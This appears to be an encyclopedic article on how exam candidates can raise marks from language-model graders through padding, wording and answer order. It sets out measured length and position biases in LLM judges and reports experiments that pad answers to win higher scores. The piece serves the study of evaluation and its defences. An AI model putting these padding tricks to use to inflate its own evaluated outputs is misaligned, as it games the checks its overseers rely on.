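# Gaming language-model graders in written exams through length, position and style

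## How language models mark written exams, and what gaming them means

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to mark written answers. Ellis Page, an American educational researcher, argued for it in 1966, and commercial engines reached the market in the late 1990s. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the latest software used for it. AI researchers use the term "LLM judge" for a language model that evaluates text. An LLM grader is an LLM judge that marks exam answers or student essays, and the term "essay-scoring engine" covers all marking software, old and new.

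The mark that a language-model grader gives an answer can depend on the answer's length, wording, layout or place in a comparison, as well as its quality. A candidate games the grader by writing to raise the mark without raising the quality that the exam measures. This definition excludes hiding instructions to the software inside an answer, which is an attack on the system, and having a model write the answer, which is a separate offence.

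### Four kinds of engine

In *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, Joanna Williamson classifies marking engines by how they turn the text of an answer into a mark. A fixed rule is enough for one-word answers, such as one that gives a mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen" and none to anyone else. Longer prose needs one of four more complex engines. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker.

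A feature-based engine marks scripts using measurable properties that its designers have chosen, such as the range of vocabulary or the number of words. There can be well over a thousand of these properties. A statistical model learns how much weight to give each one from scripts that human examiners have already marked. To mark a new script, the engine measures the properties and applies the weights. The designers also decide whether to include the length of the answer. Williamson points out that length has no meaning in itself but may bring the engine's marks closer to those of human examiners.

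A neural network trained on marked scripts has no such list, so nobody can look up what earns marks. It turns the text into numbers and adjusts its internal settings until its output matches the examiners' marks. Early versions agreed with human markers more closely than feature-based engines did, especially on longer and more complex essays, according to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026).

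Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on marked scripts. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) traces this approach from BERT, a 2018 model, to a fine-tuned version of Llama, a model that generates text.

The last kind is a general-purpose model that has not been trained on marked scripts. The operator sends it a prompt containing the mark scheme and the answer, and asks for a mark. Human judgement enters only through the mark scheme and the wording of the prompt, and Williamson cautions that telling a model to apply a mark scheme does not build the scheme into the model.

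Her comparison of the four comes down to this:

| Engine | Can an expert trace the mark? | Same answer, same mark? | Control over what earns marks | Possible sources of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Yes | Yes | Designers control it | Human marking |
| Neural network trained on marked scripts | No | Yes | Unknown without investigation | Human marking |
| Fine-tuned language model | No | Not necessarily | Unknown without investigation | Human marking and general training text |
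| Prompted general-purpose model | No | Not necessarily | Unknown without investigation | General training text |

The last column matters for gaming because human marks are themselves open to influence. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade written law answers, cites studies in which human grades rose with length and with legal jargon. An engine trained on such marks can learn the same biases. A prompted model does not learn them from marked scripts, but it may have picked up others from its general training text, which the exam body can neither choose nor fully describe.

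Exam bodies in England have a practical reason to want prompted models. They write new questions for each session and almost never try them out beforehand, so they have no marked scripts on which to train an engine for a particular question. For the same reason, they have little evidence before marking begins of how a prompted model behaves on that question.

### A marking call, step by step

A prompted model gives a mark in response to a single request, or call. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) includes the request used to have 26 language models mark answers from a mock Thai bar exam.

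The call opens with a fixed instruction that assigns the model the role of expert grader and sets out the Thai Bar Council's official grading regulation, an eight-tier scale that combines the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning. For instance, a correct conclusion earns 5 to 6 points out of 10 if the reasoning is acceptable (tier 6) and 7 to 8 if it is good (tier 7).

The question, the examiners' model answer and the candidate's answer come next. In one question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Candidates had to say whether the seller could demand the price from the company. The model answer is yes, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a third party who acts in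 good faith. One candidate reached the right conclusion but never named that section.

The model must return exactly three fields in JSON, a text format that software can read: a tier, a score within that tier's range, and a paragraph of justification. A program can then take the mark from the score field. For this candidate, Claude 4.6 Opus returned tier 6, a score of 5.5 and a remark on the missing section. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer 6, and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5. The three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, because the regulation does not specify how many marks to deduct for a missing section.

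A model's justification is a poor guide to how it reached the mark. In the English translation of this answer, the candidate cites only Section 66 of the Code, but all three models and one of the human examiners credited the candidate with citing Section 1023. Williamson cites earlier research warning that a model's stated reasons may rationalise a mark that is actually based on biasing features. An exam body therefore cannot rule out a length bias by checking that no justification mentions length.

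The last step, converting the model's text into a number, creates further problems. Prompted models have occasionally returned a punctuation mark instead of a score. Designers respond by specifying strict formats. For example, the German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) requires a single JSON object with one entry for each criterion, and allows only a short quotation or paraphrase from the answer as evidence. Even a correctly formatted mark depends on details unrelated to the candidate. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) includes among these the wording of the prompt and how the system selects each word of its output. Akarajaradwong and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls how random that selection is, to zero, but note that even this does not guarantee identical output every time.

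Of everything that goes into the call, the candidate supplies one part, the answer. Gaming has to work through that part alone.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The Thai call is an example of single-answer scoring, in which the model marks each answer on its own against a scale. In pairwise comparison the model receives two candidates' answers and picks the better one. Statistical software then turns many such choices into marks. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer *i* a hidden quality score θ*ᵢ* and assumes that

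P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θ*ᵢ*) / (exp(θ*ᵢ*) + exp(θ*ⱼ*)).

An answer wins half the time against one with an equal score and about 73% of the time against one that scores one unit lower. The software looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which applies the method to conference papers, argues that such choices are affected less than single scores when a marker's sense of the scale drifts.

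No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains why the organisation, which runs comparative judgement for schools, prefers comparing scripts in pairs. It first had language models mark scripts singly against a rubric and found large errors that it could not explain. When it switched to pairs, the models agreed with human judges about 80% of the time. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports a No More Marking trial with 5,251 year 7 students (aged 11 to 12) from 44 schools, in which the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. Human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time in an earlier assessment, so the two percentages, both from No More Marking, are not strictly comparable.

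*JudgmentBench* (2026) offers some outside support for pairwise comparison. In the study, practising attorneys graded legal answers written at three levels of quality. Nagl reports that their pairwise choices had a correlation of .91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only .15. GPT-5.4 also followed the attorneys' orderings better when comparing pairs than when using the rubric, though only at .38 against .20. Nagl still thinks that pairwise comparison, as currently used, suits league tables better than exams. A preference alone gives the candidate no reasons tied to stated criteria, and the grade may shift when the other candidates change.

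That dependence on other candidates also means that gaming can harm their results. Each comparison a padded script wins is one that another candidate's script loses, whereas under single-answer scoring a padded script can gain marks without changing anyone else's.

When a model compares answers in pairs, their order can also affect the result. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, and answer B a 55% chance when B comes first. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 125% because the model favors whichever answer comes first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes this kind of inconsistency as a known fault of LLM comparisons. Single-answer scoring carries some of the same risk, because one call to the model can include several answers. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) includes a template that does this, with an instruction to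 grade each answer independently.

### Measuring agreement with examiners

Researchers usually evaluate an engine by how closely its marks agree with those of human examiners, most often using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). QWK squares the gap between two markers on each script, so a gap of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the average squared gap with the average that randomly shuffling one marker's marks among the scripts would produce. Identical marks give a QWK of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

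Suppose an examiner gives five scripts the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three invented engines mark the same scripts.

| Engine | Its marks | Exact matches | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.86 |
| B | 5, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.20 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 of 5 | 0 |

Engine A's average squared gap is 0.4, against 2.8 under random shuffling, so it scores 1 − 0.4/2.8, or 0.86. Engine B matches the examiner more often but gives full marks to the worst script. That one error raises its average squared gap to 3.2, against 4.0 under shuffling, so it scores only 0.2. Engine C gives every script the middle mark and scores 0, even though some of its marks match the examiner's.

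A QWK means little without the figure for human markers on the same task. Nagl's survey reports that three experts agreed with each other at .49 on answers to Swiss law exams, while an instructor and assistants agreed at .91 on a German public-law exam. An engine at .60 would look good compared with the first group but poor compared with the second. Collections of scripts with two independent human marks make this comparison possible. For *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) assembled 32,534 such answers from mock GCSEs, which are practice versions of the national exams that UK pupils take at about 16.

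### Bias, gaming and exploitability

The construct is the knowledge or skill that an exam is meant to measure. According to Nagl, the construct in a law exam includes spotting the issues, stating the rules, applying them to the facts and weighing arguments. A surface feature is a property of an answer, such as word count or layout, that can change without affecting the quality being measured.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* gives an example in which a question asks for the function of the mitochondria. The reference answer is that they generate most of the cell's supply of ATP, a source of chemical energy, and the student has written that "the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell". If the student added that this role is very important and should not be underestimated, the answer would be longer but contain no more biology. The two versions are a matched pair, meaning that they differ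 only in the feature being tested. If the longer one earns a higher mark, the grader has a length bias, meaning that length changes the mark while the content stays constant. Style bias is the same effect from wording, register or formatting, such as replacing "is" with "constitutes" or putting the sentence in bold. Position bias is a change in the judgement caused by the order of the answers or of the parts of the prompt.

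Exploitability is the rise in the software's mark that gaming brings, minus the rise that a human marker would give for the same change. If padding lifts an essay from 5 to 7 with the software and from 5 to 5.5 with an examiner, the exploitability is 1.5 marks. The subtraction leaves out any weakness that the software shares with human markers. An exploitability of zero therefore does not show that the marks are valid, since the examiner and the software may be making the same mistake.

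### When a candidate can use a bias

A candidate can exploit a bias only if they control the feature that triggers it, know or correctly guess whether that feature raises or lowers the mark, and can act on that under exam conditions.

Candidates usually cannot exploit position bias, because the exam body's software decides which of two scripts comes first. The bias is still unfair, since it makes marks depend partly on luck. Candidates often cannot exploit formatting either. Most candidates in England write by hand, so software would first have to transcribe the scanned scripts. Williamson adds that a language model used for transcription can "correct" apparent errors, so that some features of the candidate's writing never reach the marking engine.

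Knowledge is easier to get, because English exam bodies publish past papers and "write more" is an easy guess. But a candidate who pads an answer for an engine without a length bias has wasted the effort. According to an earlier framework that Williamson cites, candidates can be expected to adapt once they know that software will mark them, and to put their energy into whatever it can analyse. She also says that gaming might grow over the years as awareness of the scoring spreads.

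How candidates can game the grader depends on the form of the exam. In an invigilated exam, they control length and wording but have a fixed time, one attempt and no feedback, so they have to prepare any gaming beforehand, through memorised phrases, a stock introduction or a habit of filling the page. Padding also takes time away from writing new content. In an open-book exam, candidates do not need to memorise, because they can copy in prepared passages or material from the case in front of them. Nagl lists copying the case, padding and fake citations among the things that should never raise a score.

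Coursework gives candidates the most room to game the grader, because they have weeks to try out several versions. If the exam body uses a prompted general-purpose model, a candidate may be able to buy access to the same model or a similar one, give it the published mark scheme and compare its marks for successive drafts. Candidates cannot do this with an engine that the exam body keeps private. A strict word limit prevents most gaming through length, but candidates can still adjust wording and layout.

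### Honest good writing

Many changes that raise a mark are improvements, and some mark schemes explicitly reward them. Nagl describes proposals in German law to award 15 to 25% of the points for structure, legal style and language. One of the prompts in *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), a system for marking short answers, lists clarity as a criterion alongside correctness and completeness. Under schemes like these, a candidate who reorganises a muddled answer deserves the extra marks even if the facts stay the same, although the same change should earn nothing in the mitochondria question.

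Length is harder to classify because it goes with knowledge. A candidate who knows more can write more, and in more exact terms, so a link between marks and length or vocabulary can be partly deserved. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found that AI marks were oversensitive to both. Added words deserve marks when they do something the mark scheme credits, such as giving a further example that supports the claim, raising and answering a counter-argument, or supplying a missing step in a calculation, but not when they only restate the claim in grander language.

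Gaming a grader means exploiting its biases on purpose, but pupils can also benefit from those biases without meaning to. Williamson worries about pupils learning a particularly bland or flowery style because the marking system happens to reward it. A pupil who picked up that style in good faith from a teacher gains as much as one who adopted it to get a higher mark.

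## Why close agreement with human markers does not rule out gaming

A high QWK shows that software and examiners gave similar marks to one set of scripts. If the candidates who wrote those scripts had no reason to write for the software, the figure is weak evidence about candidates who do. According to a framework Williamson cites on how candidates adapt, statistics gathered under conditions unlike those of the real exam may misrepresent the quality of the marks. She also quotes Dorsey and colleagues (2024), who state that software and human marks can correlate highly even when software and humans focus on different features.

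### Construct-irrelevant variance

Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, says a test can fail to measure its construct either by leaving out part of it or by letting something else affect the scores. He calls the second fault construct-irrelevant variance, a term he limits to consistent effects. A marker's random slips tend to cancel out over many questions, but a preference for long answers favours the same candidates every time.

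Construct-irrelevant variance can push scores down or up. A science paper with difficult reading passages gives poor readers lower marks than their science deserves. A candidate who already knows the passage in a reading test can earn too high a mark. Messick calls this second kind construct-irrelevant easiness. Padding also belongs to this kind, except that the candidates create the easiness themselves.

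A grader can come to depend on length without anyone intending it, because length tends to go with knowledge in ordinary scripts and so helps to predict the examiner's mark. Williamson distinguishes software that predicts human marks from software that replicates human marking. Software can predict marks without marking the way an examiner does, and agreement statistics alone show only that the marks match. A prediction based partly on length becomes unreliable when a candidate adds words without adding knowledge.

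Messick argues that no single correlation can establish validity. He thinks it is probably more revealing to change something experimentally and study how scores respond, as one does with a matched pair.

### A worked example

Suppose that an examiner's mark equals the quality of the answer, *Q*, and that software computes its own mark, *M*, from quality and length, *L*:

*M* = 0.7*Q* + 0.3*L*.

*Q* and *L* are both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The agreement between software and examiner can be calculated in three steps.

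1. The variance of *M* is 0.7² + 0.3² + (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.832, so its SD is √0.832, or 0.912.
2. The covariance of *M* with *Q* is 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.88.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two SDs: 0.88 / (0.912 × 1) = 0.965.

Most exam bodies would be very pleased with agreement of 0.965 between the software and the examiner. But a candidate who pads an answer until it is two standard deviations (SDs) longer adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to *M*, a gain of 0.6 / 0.912 = 0.66 SDs of the software's marks. The examiner would give no extra marks for the padding, so the whole gain counts as exploitability.

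If a random 5% of candidates pad by that amount, the yes-or-no variable for padding has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Padding therefore adds 0.6² × 0.0475 = 0.0171 to the variance of *M*, which becomes 0.849, with an SD of 0.921. The covariance with *Q* stays at 0.88, because the padders are on average no better or worse than anyone else. The correlation becomes 0.88 / 0.921 = 0.955.

A fall of 0.01 would be easy to miss, yet the padders gain a lot. If marks follow a bell curve and the top 10% would normally earn the highest grade, padding raises a random candidate's chance of that grade from 10% to about 27%, provided the grade boundary doesn't move. The padders, who are 5% of the candidates, then receive about 12% of the top grades.

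The linear model gives every extra word the same value, whereas a real grader may stop rewarding length at some point or penalise obvious repetition. It also ignores the time that padding takes in a timed exam. It assumes that the candidates who pad are a random sample, which is unlikely, and if weaker candidates pad more, the correlation falls further. It also leaves out that examiners disagree with each other and may reward length themselves. The example proves only that a grader can agree closely with human markers and still give a large reward for padding. Experiments are needed to measure how much a particular grader rewards it.

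### Which candidates have reason to pad

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can change what the decision-maker sees. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, families would soon buy books they didn't read to get their children admitted.

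"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features, at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, and he makes the change only if it costs less than that. Jury wants her decisions to match what Contestant deserved before he changed anything.

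In an exam, the rule consists of the grader and a grade boundary. Take the weights from the worked example and suppose that each SD of padding takes the candidate 1 unit of effort. A candidate whose mark is 0.1 SDs below the boundary needs about 0.3 SDs of extra length, which takes little effort. One who is a full SD below needs about 3 SDs, which takes more effort than the grade is worth, so this candidate does not pad. Padding is worthwhile for everyone less than 0.66 SDs below the boundary, and most worthwhile for those just under it.

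Candidates rarely know exactly what mark they will get. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who may not fully understand the rule and who put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability. On that assumption, candidates who expect to finish slightly above the boundary also have reason to pad their answers, in case they score lower than expected. Where every mark counts, as in a ranking, anyone who can pad with little effort has reason to do so.

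Hardt and colleagues prove that when the money or effort a change takes depends only on how far it moves someone up a scale, as with buying books, Jury can do almost as well as possible by setting a single threshold and raising it to allow for the gaming she expects. That would be a poor solution for an exam, because candidates who deserve the grade but fall between the old boundary and the new one would have to pad their answers to get it, and the honest ones would be marked down.

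For more general models of the cost of gaming, Hardt and colleagues show that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than its close neighbours. Keeping the rule secret is not dependable either, since details leak and outsiders can infer a rule from its results. Still, on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a classifier that Hardt and colleagues designed to account for gaming beat a standard one, even when there was little gaming and their estimate of its cost was wrong. This result may not carry over to exams, because candidates and spammers face very different costs.

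### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people start to rely on it to control something. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind such collapses, all of which can occur in marking.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without gaming, because choosing the scripts with the highest marks also selects those whose marks are too high by chance or through bias. In the worked example, scripts marked 2 SDs above the mean have an average quality 1.93 SDs above it, a trivial shortfall. Padded scripts with the same mark have an average quality only about 1.3 SDs above the mean.

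Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure moves outside the range where anyone checked it. Length may track quality between 200 and 600 words in the scripts used to test a grader, but that doesn't show that it does so at 1,500 words. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that behaviour can change sharply and with little warning.

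Causal Goodhart occurs when the people in charge treat a correlation as a cause and act on it. An exam body might notice that long answers score well and advise schools to have pupils write more. Answers would then get longer without pupils knowing any more.

Deliberate gaming is the adversarial form, in which a candidate who wants marks exploits a measure that the exam body uses to reward knowledge.

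The harm from gaming depends on the grader's largest errors as well as its typical ones. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that a long tail, where very large gaps are not especially rare, favours the strong form. For an exam body, this suggests that a grader with many small errors may be safer than one that is usually right but occasionally gives full marks to nonsense, because candidates seeking marks will look for the nonsense that earns them. Experiments that repeatedly rewrite answers to please a grader, covered later, measure this directly.

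### What gaming would look like over several sittings

If candidates learn that a grader gives higher marks for a feature, more of them should use it at each sitting, and the software's marks should rise. Examiners' marks on the same scripts should stay level, or fall if candidates give up revision time to practise padding. The worked example shows this pattern as a larger share of candidates pad their answers. The QWK column is for a case where the software's and examiner's marks start with the same average and spread, and the exam body does not rescale later marks.

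| Candidates who pad | Rise in average length (SDs) | Rise in average software mark (SDs) | Correlation, software and examiner | QWK, software and examiner | Correlation, length and examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.928 | 0.915 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.916 | 0.871 | 0.42 |
| All | 2.00 | 0.66 | 0.965 | 0.793 | 0.60 |

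As more candidates pad their answers, the correlation between the software's marks and the examiners' falls at first, then recovers completely once everyone pads by the same amount, because every mark rises equally and the candidates' order is the same as if nobody had padded. An exam body that watched only this correlation could conclude that the problem had gone away. QWK keeps falling because it also penalises a difference in the overall level of marks, but rescaling the software's marks to match the examiners' average would hide that fall too.

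The correlation between answer length and the examiner's mark is a more sensitive early sign of padding. When 5% of candidates pad their answers, it falls by 0.05, five times as much as the correlation between the software's marks and the examiner's.

None of these signs proves gaming by itself. Answers may grow longer because the question changed, because candidates began typing instead of writing by hand, or because teaching improved. If teaching improved, examiners' marks should rise too, so the comparison needs fresh human marking at each sitting, to a constant standard. The checks for drift between sittings described later rely on this comparison.

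### When the feature takes skill

Some surface features, such as precise vocabulary and well-controlled sentences, usually take years of reading and practice to produce. A grader that rewards them may therefore mostly reward able candidates, and trying to game it may itself be educational. This objection is sound in some exams.

The case for rewarding a skill is clearest when the skill is part of what the test is meant to measure. Messick's example is the ability to communicate mathematical ideas. This might well count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but American curriculum standards made it part of a broader ability called "mathematical power", and it deserves credit in a test of that ability. He concedes that the line is contentious. Relevance also depends on how the result is used. If a university wants only to predict who will cope with a course full of essays, fluent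 writing is relevant even in a biology exam, though it still distorts the mark as a measure of biology.

The objection can also hold when learning the subject is the way to produce the feature with the least effort. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when this is true for a class with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour spent on cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour spent looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework. Each shortcut raises its own score faster than studying does. But matching the gains from one hour of study on both scores takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of looking up answers, so the teacher can weight the scores so that studying is the best use of time. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each, the shortcuts would take 40 minutes in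 total, and under any weighting, a student who cared only about marks would have no reason to spend all their time studying.

The same arithmetic applies to a grader. In the worked example, suppose an hour of revision raises quality by 0.1 SDs and length by 0.06 SDs, because the candidate has more to say. That adds 0.088 to the software's mark. An hour spent memorising stock phrases that lengthen an answer by 0.5 SDs adds 0.15, so the candidate gains more by memorising. If the phrases added only 0.2 SDs of length, they would raise the mark by 0.06, and the candidate would gain more by revising.

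This defence therefore applies poorly to length and stock phrases, which students can easily produce without knowing the subject. It applies better to sustained control of style, at least in an invigilated exam where nobody else can write the prose for them. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator chooses the weights and knows how effort turns into features. The designers of a feature-based engine can reduce the weight on length if padding raises marks too much, but an exam body that prompts a general-purpose model can only reword the prompt and test whether the marks change.

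## Experiments on the length of answers

Repetition, filler and elaboration can all make an answer longer. Repetition makes the same point again, in the same words or new ones. Filler adds sentences that earn no marks under the mark scheme, such as a restatement of the question. Elaboration adds content, such as a reason, an example or a missing step. Repetition and filler are padding, while elaboration can deserve extra marks.

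Researchers usually have a language model write the longer version of an answer, and the wording of the request affects what the model adds. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) asks the model for sentences that are on topic but "semantically redundant", which should produce filler. *One Bias After Another* (2026) asks for more explanation, more detail at each step and additional context, which should produce elaboration. An experiment that mixes filler and elaboration cannot show whether the judge responded to the length or to the content.

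### The repetitive-list test

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of padding in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge then compared the original answer with the padded one, and failed the test if it preferred the padded one.

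Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they were not choosing at random. With only 23 answers, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's failure rate runs from about 1% to 28%. GPT-4 also wrote the rephrased lists that it later judged. Even so, the gap between GPT-4 and the other two judges is far too large to be chance, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

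### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval tests chatbots on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a GPT-4 judge compares the chatbot's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and gives a probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. Developers could raise it by making their chatbots wordier, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) devised a three-step statistical correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

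1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference between chatbot *m* and baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

   P(*m* beats *b*) = logistic[(θ*ₘ* − θ*_b*) + φ tanh(Δ/*s*) + (ψ*ₘ* − ψ*_b*)γ*ₓ*]

Here logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The θ terms are the general quality of each model. Δ is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ*ₓ*, which may affect the two models differently.

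2. Set the length term to zero, as if the two answers had the same length, and leave the other terms alone.

3. Average the new predictions over all the instructions.

The tanh function keeps the length difference between −1 and 1, so each extra sentence matters less than the one before. If the two models are equally good and φ is 0.5, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins 59% of the time, and an answer that is longer by three wins 62%. Setting the length term to zero returns both figures to 50%.

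Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling chatbots to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, had a win rate of 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose, and the correction narrowed this range to 41.9%–51.6%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4% without the correction and from 25.3% to 30.3% with it. The correction also raised the rank correlation between the test's ranking of chatbots and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement was weak (*p* = 0.07).

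The correction for length can itself be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers lost, but the regression attributed their losses to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ, the length coefficient, lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

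### When the longer answer is better

A chatbot told to give more detail usually adds some content, so part of the rise in its win rate may be deserved. The correction removes that part too. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had people and a GPT-4 judge compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it wrote under other instructions. The table gives the win rates against the ordinary answers.

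| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge was within about 5 percentage points of the human figures, while the corrected judge was off by 7 to 24 points. Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 50 points when the judge chose the winner and by 51 when people did, so on these answers the judge did not reward length more than people did. People may have a length bias of their own, but this comparison cannot detect it.

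Hu and colleagues also tried to lengthen answers without adding information. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost to the single copy, and long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. The judge still made mistakes, such as choosing GPT-4's very long, redundant answer to a question about whether a tweet was offensive when people preferred a shorter one. The study measures information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is, not by how much of it a mark scheme would credit.

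An exam body that applied the length correction would take marks from a candidate who gave three valid reasons instead of one. It would also struggle to estimate the correction. AlpacaEval estimates φ for each chatbot from 805 comparisons, but a candidate writes only a handful of answers, so the exam body would have to use one value of φ for everybody. Since candidates who know more tend to write more, that value would include some of the reward for knowledge.

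Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers only with others of similar length, in bands 200 words wide. With this method, the judge's win rates came within about 1 point of the human win rates. Pairwise marking could use the same method, but it would still need some comparisons between short and long scripts so that the Bradley–Terry model could put the bands on one scale.

### Judges from 2024 onwards

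*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025 on padding and on trimming. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stretched 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length, adding detail but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair of original and padded answers a tie. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

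| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Three of the judges therefore had a clear length bias. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version by a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. A summary line in the paper, that all five judges preferred the shorter version, contradicts these figures. Soumik also tried several remedies, including a five-criterion rubric and an instruction to reason step by step, but none reduced the bias in every model. No human judged the stretched answers, so some of the added detail may have made an answer clearer.

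For the trimming test, Soumik cut 25 full answers to roughly 40% of their length. All five judges chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. A judge with a pure length bias would make the same choice, so the result is informative mainly about GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which rewarded extra length when it added content but not when it added filler.

The bias has reversed in some reward models, which score text during the training of other models. *One Bias After Another* tested whether five of them could choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school maths problems. An older one, built on DeBERTa, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise. Four newer ones chose correctly 75% to 85% of the time when the correct solution was concise but only 56% to 71% of the time when it was verbose. The verbose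 solutions set out their steps more fully, so a grader with this reversed bias could penalise maths candidates for showing their working. Prompted graders may behave differently from reward models, though.

### Padding student answers

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, padded real student answers and had software mark them again. The answers came from a test of personal and professional skills run by Acuity Insights, which employs both researchers. One question describes two friends who disagree over how to lead a group project and asks how they could have worked better with the group. The scoring system uses GPT-5 family models to identify relevant behaviour, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. A regression trained on human ratings then turns the findings into a score from 1 to 5.

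The researchers took 545 answers from 318 students and added a different kind of text in each condition. Cohen's *d* gives the change in score in standard deviations.

| Text added | Mean length (words) | Mean score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
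| A stock sentence | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Repetition lowered the score, and filler made no difference even when it lengthened the answer by 77%. The stock sentence, in which the student promises to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", raised the score slightly. The standard deviation of the scores also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, as it would if weak answers gained most. A student could memorise such a sentence and reuse it in many answers. However, it is the only addition that responds to the question, so human markers might credit it too. Nobody re-marked the padded answers by hand, so it is unknown whether the sentence exploits the grader.

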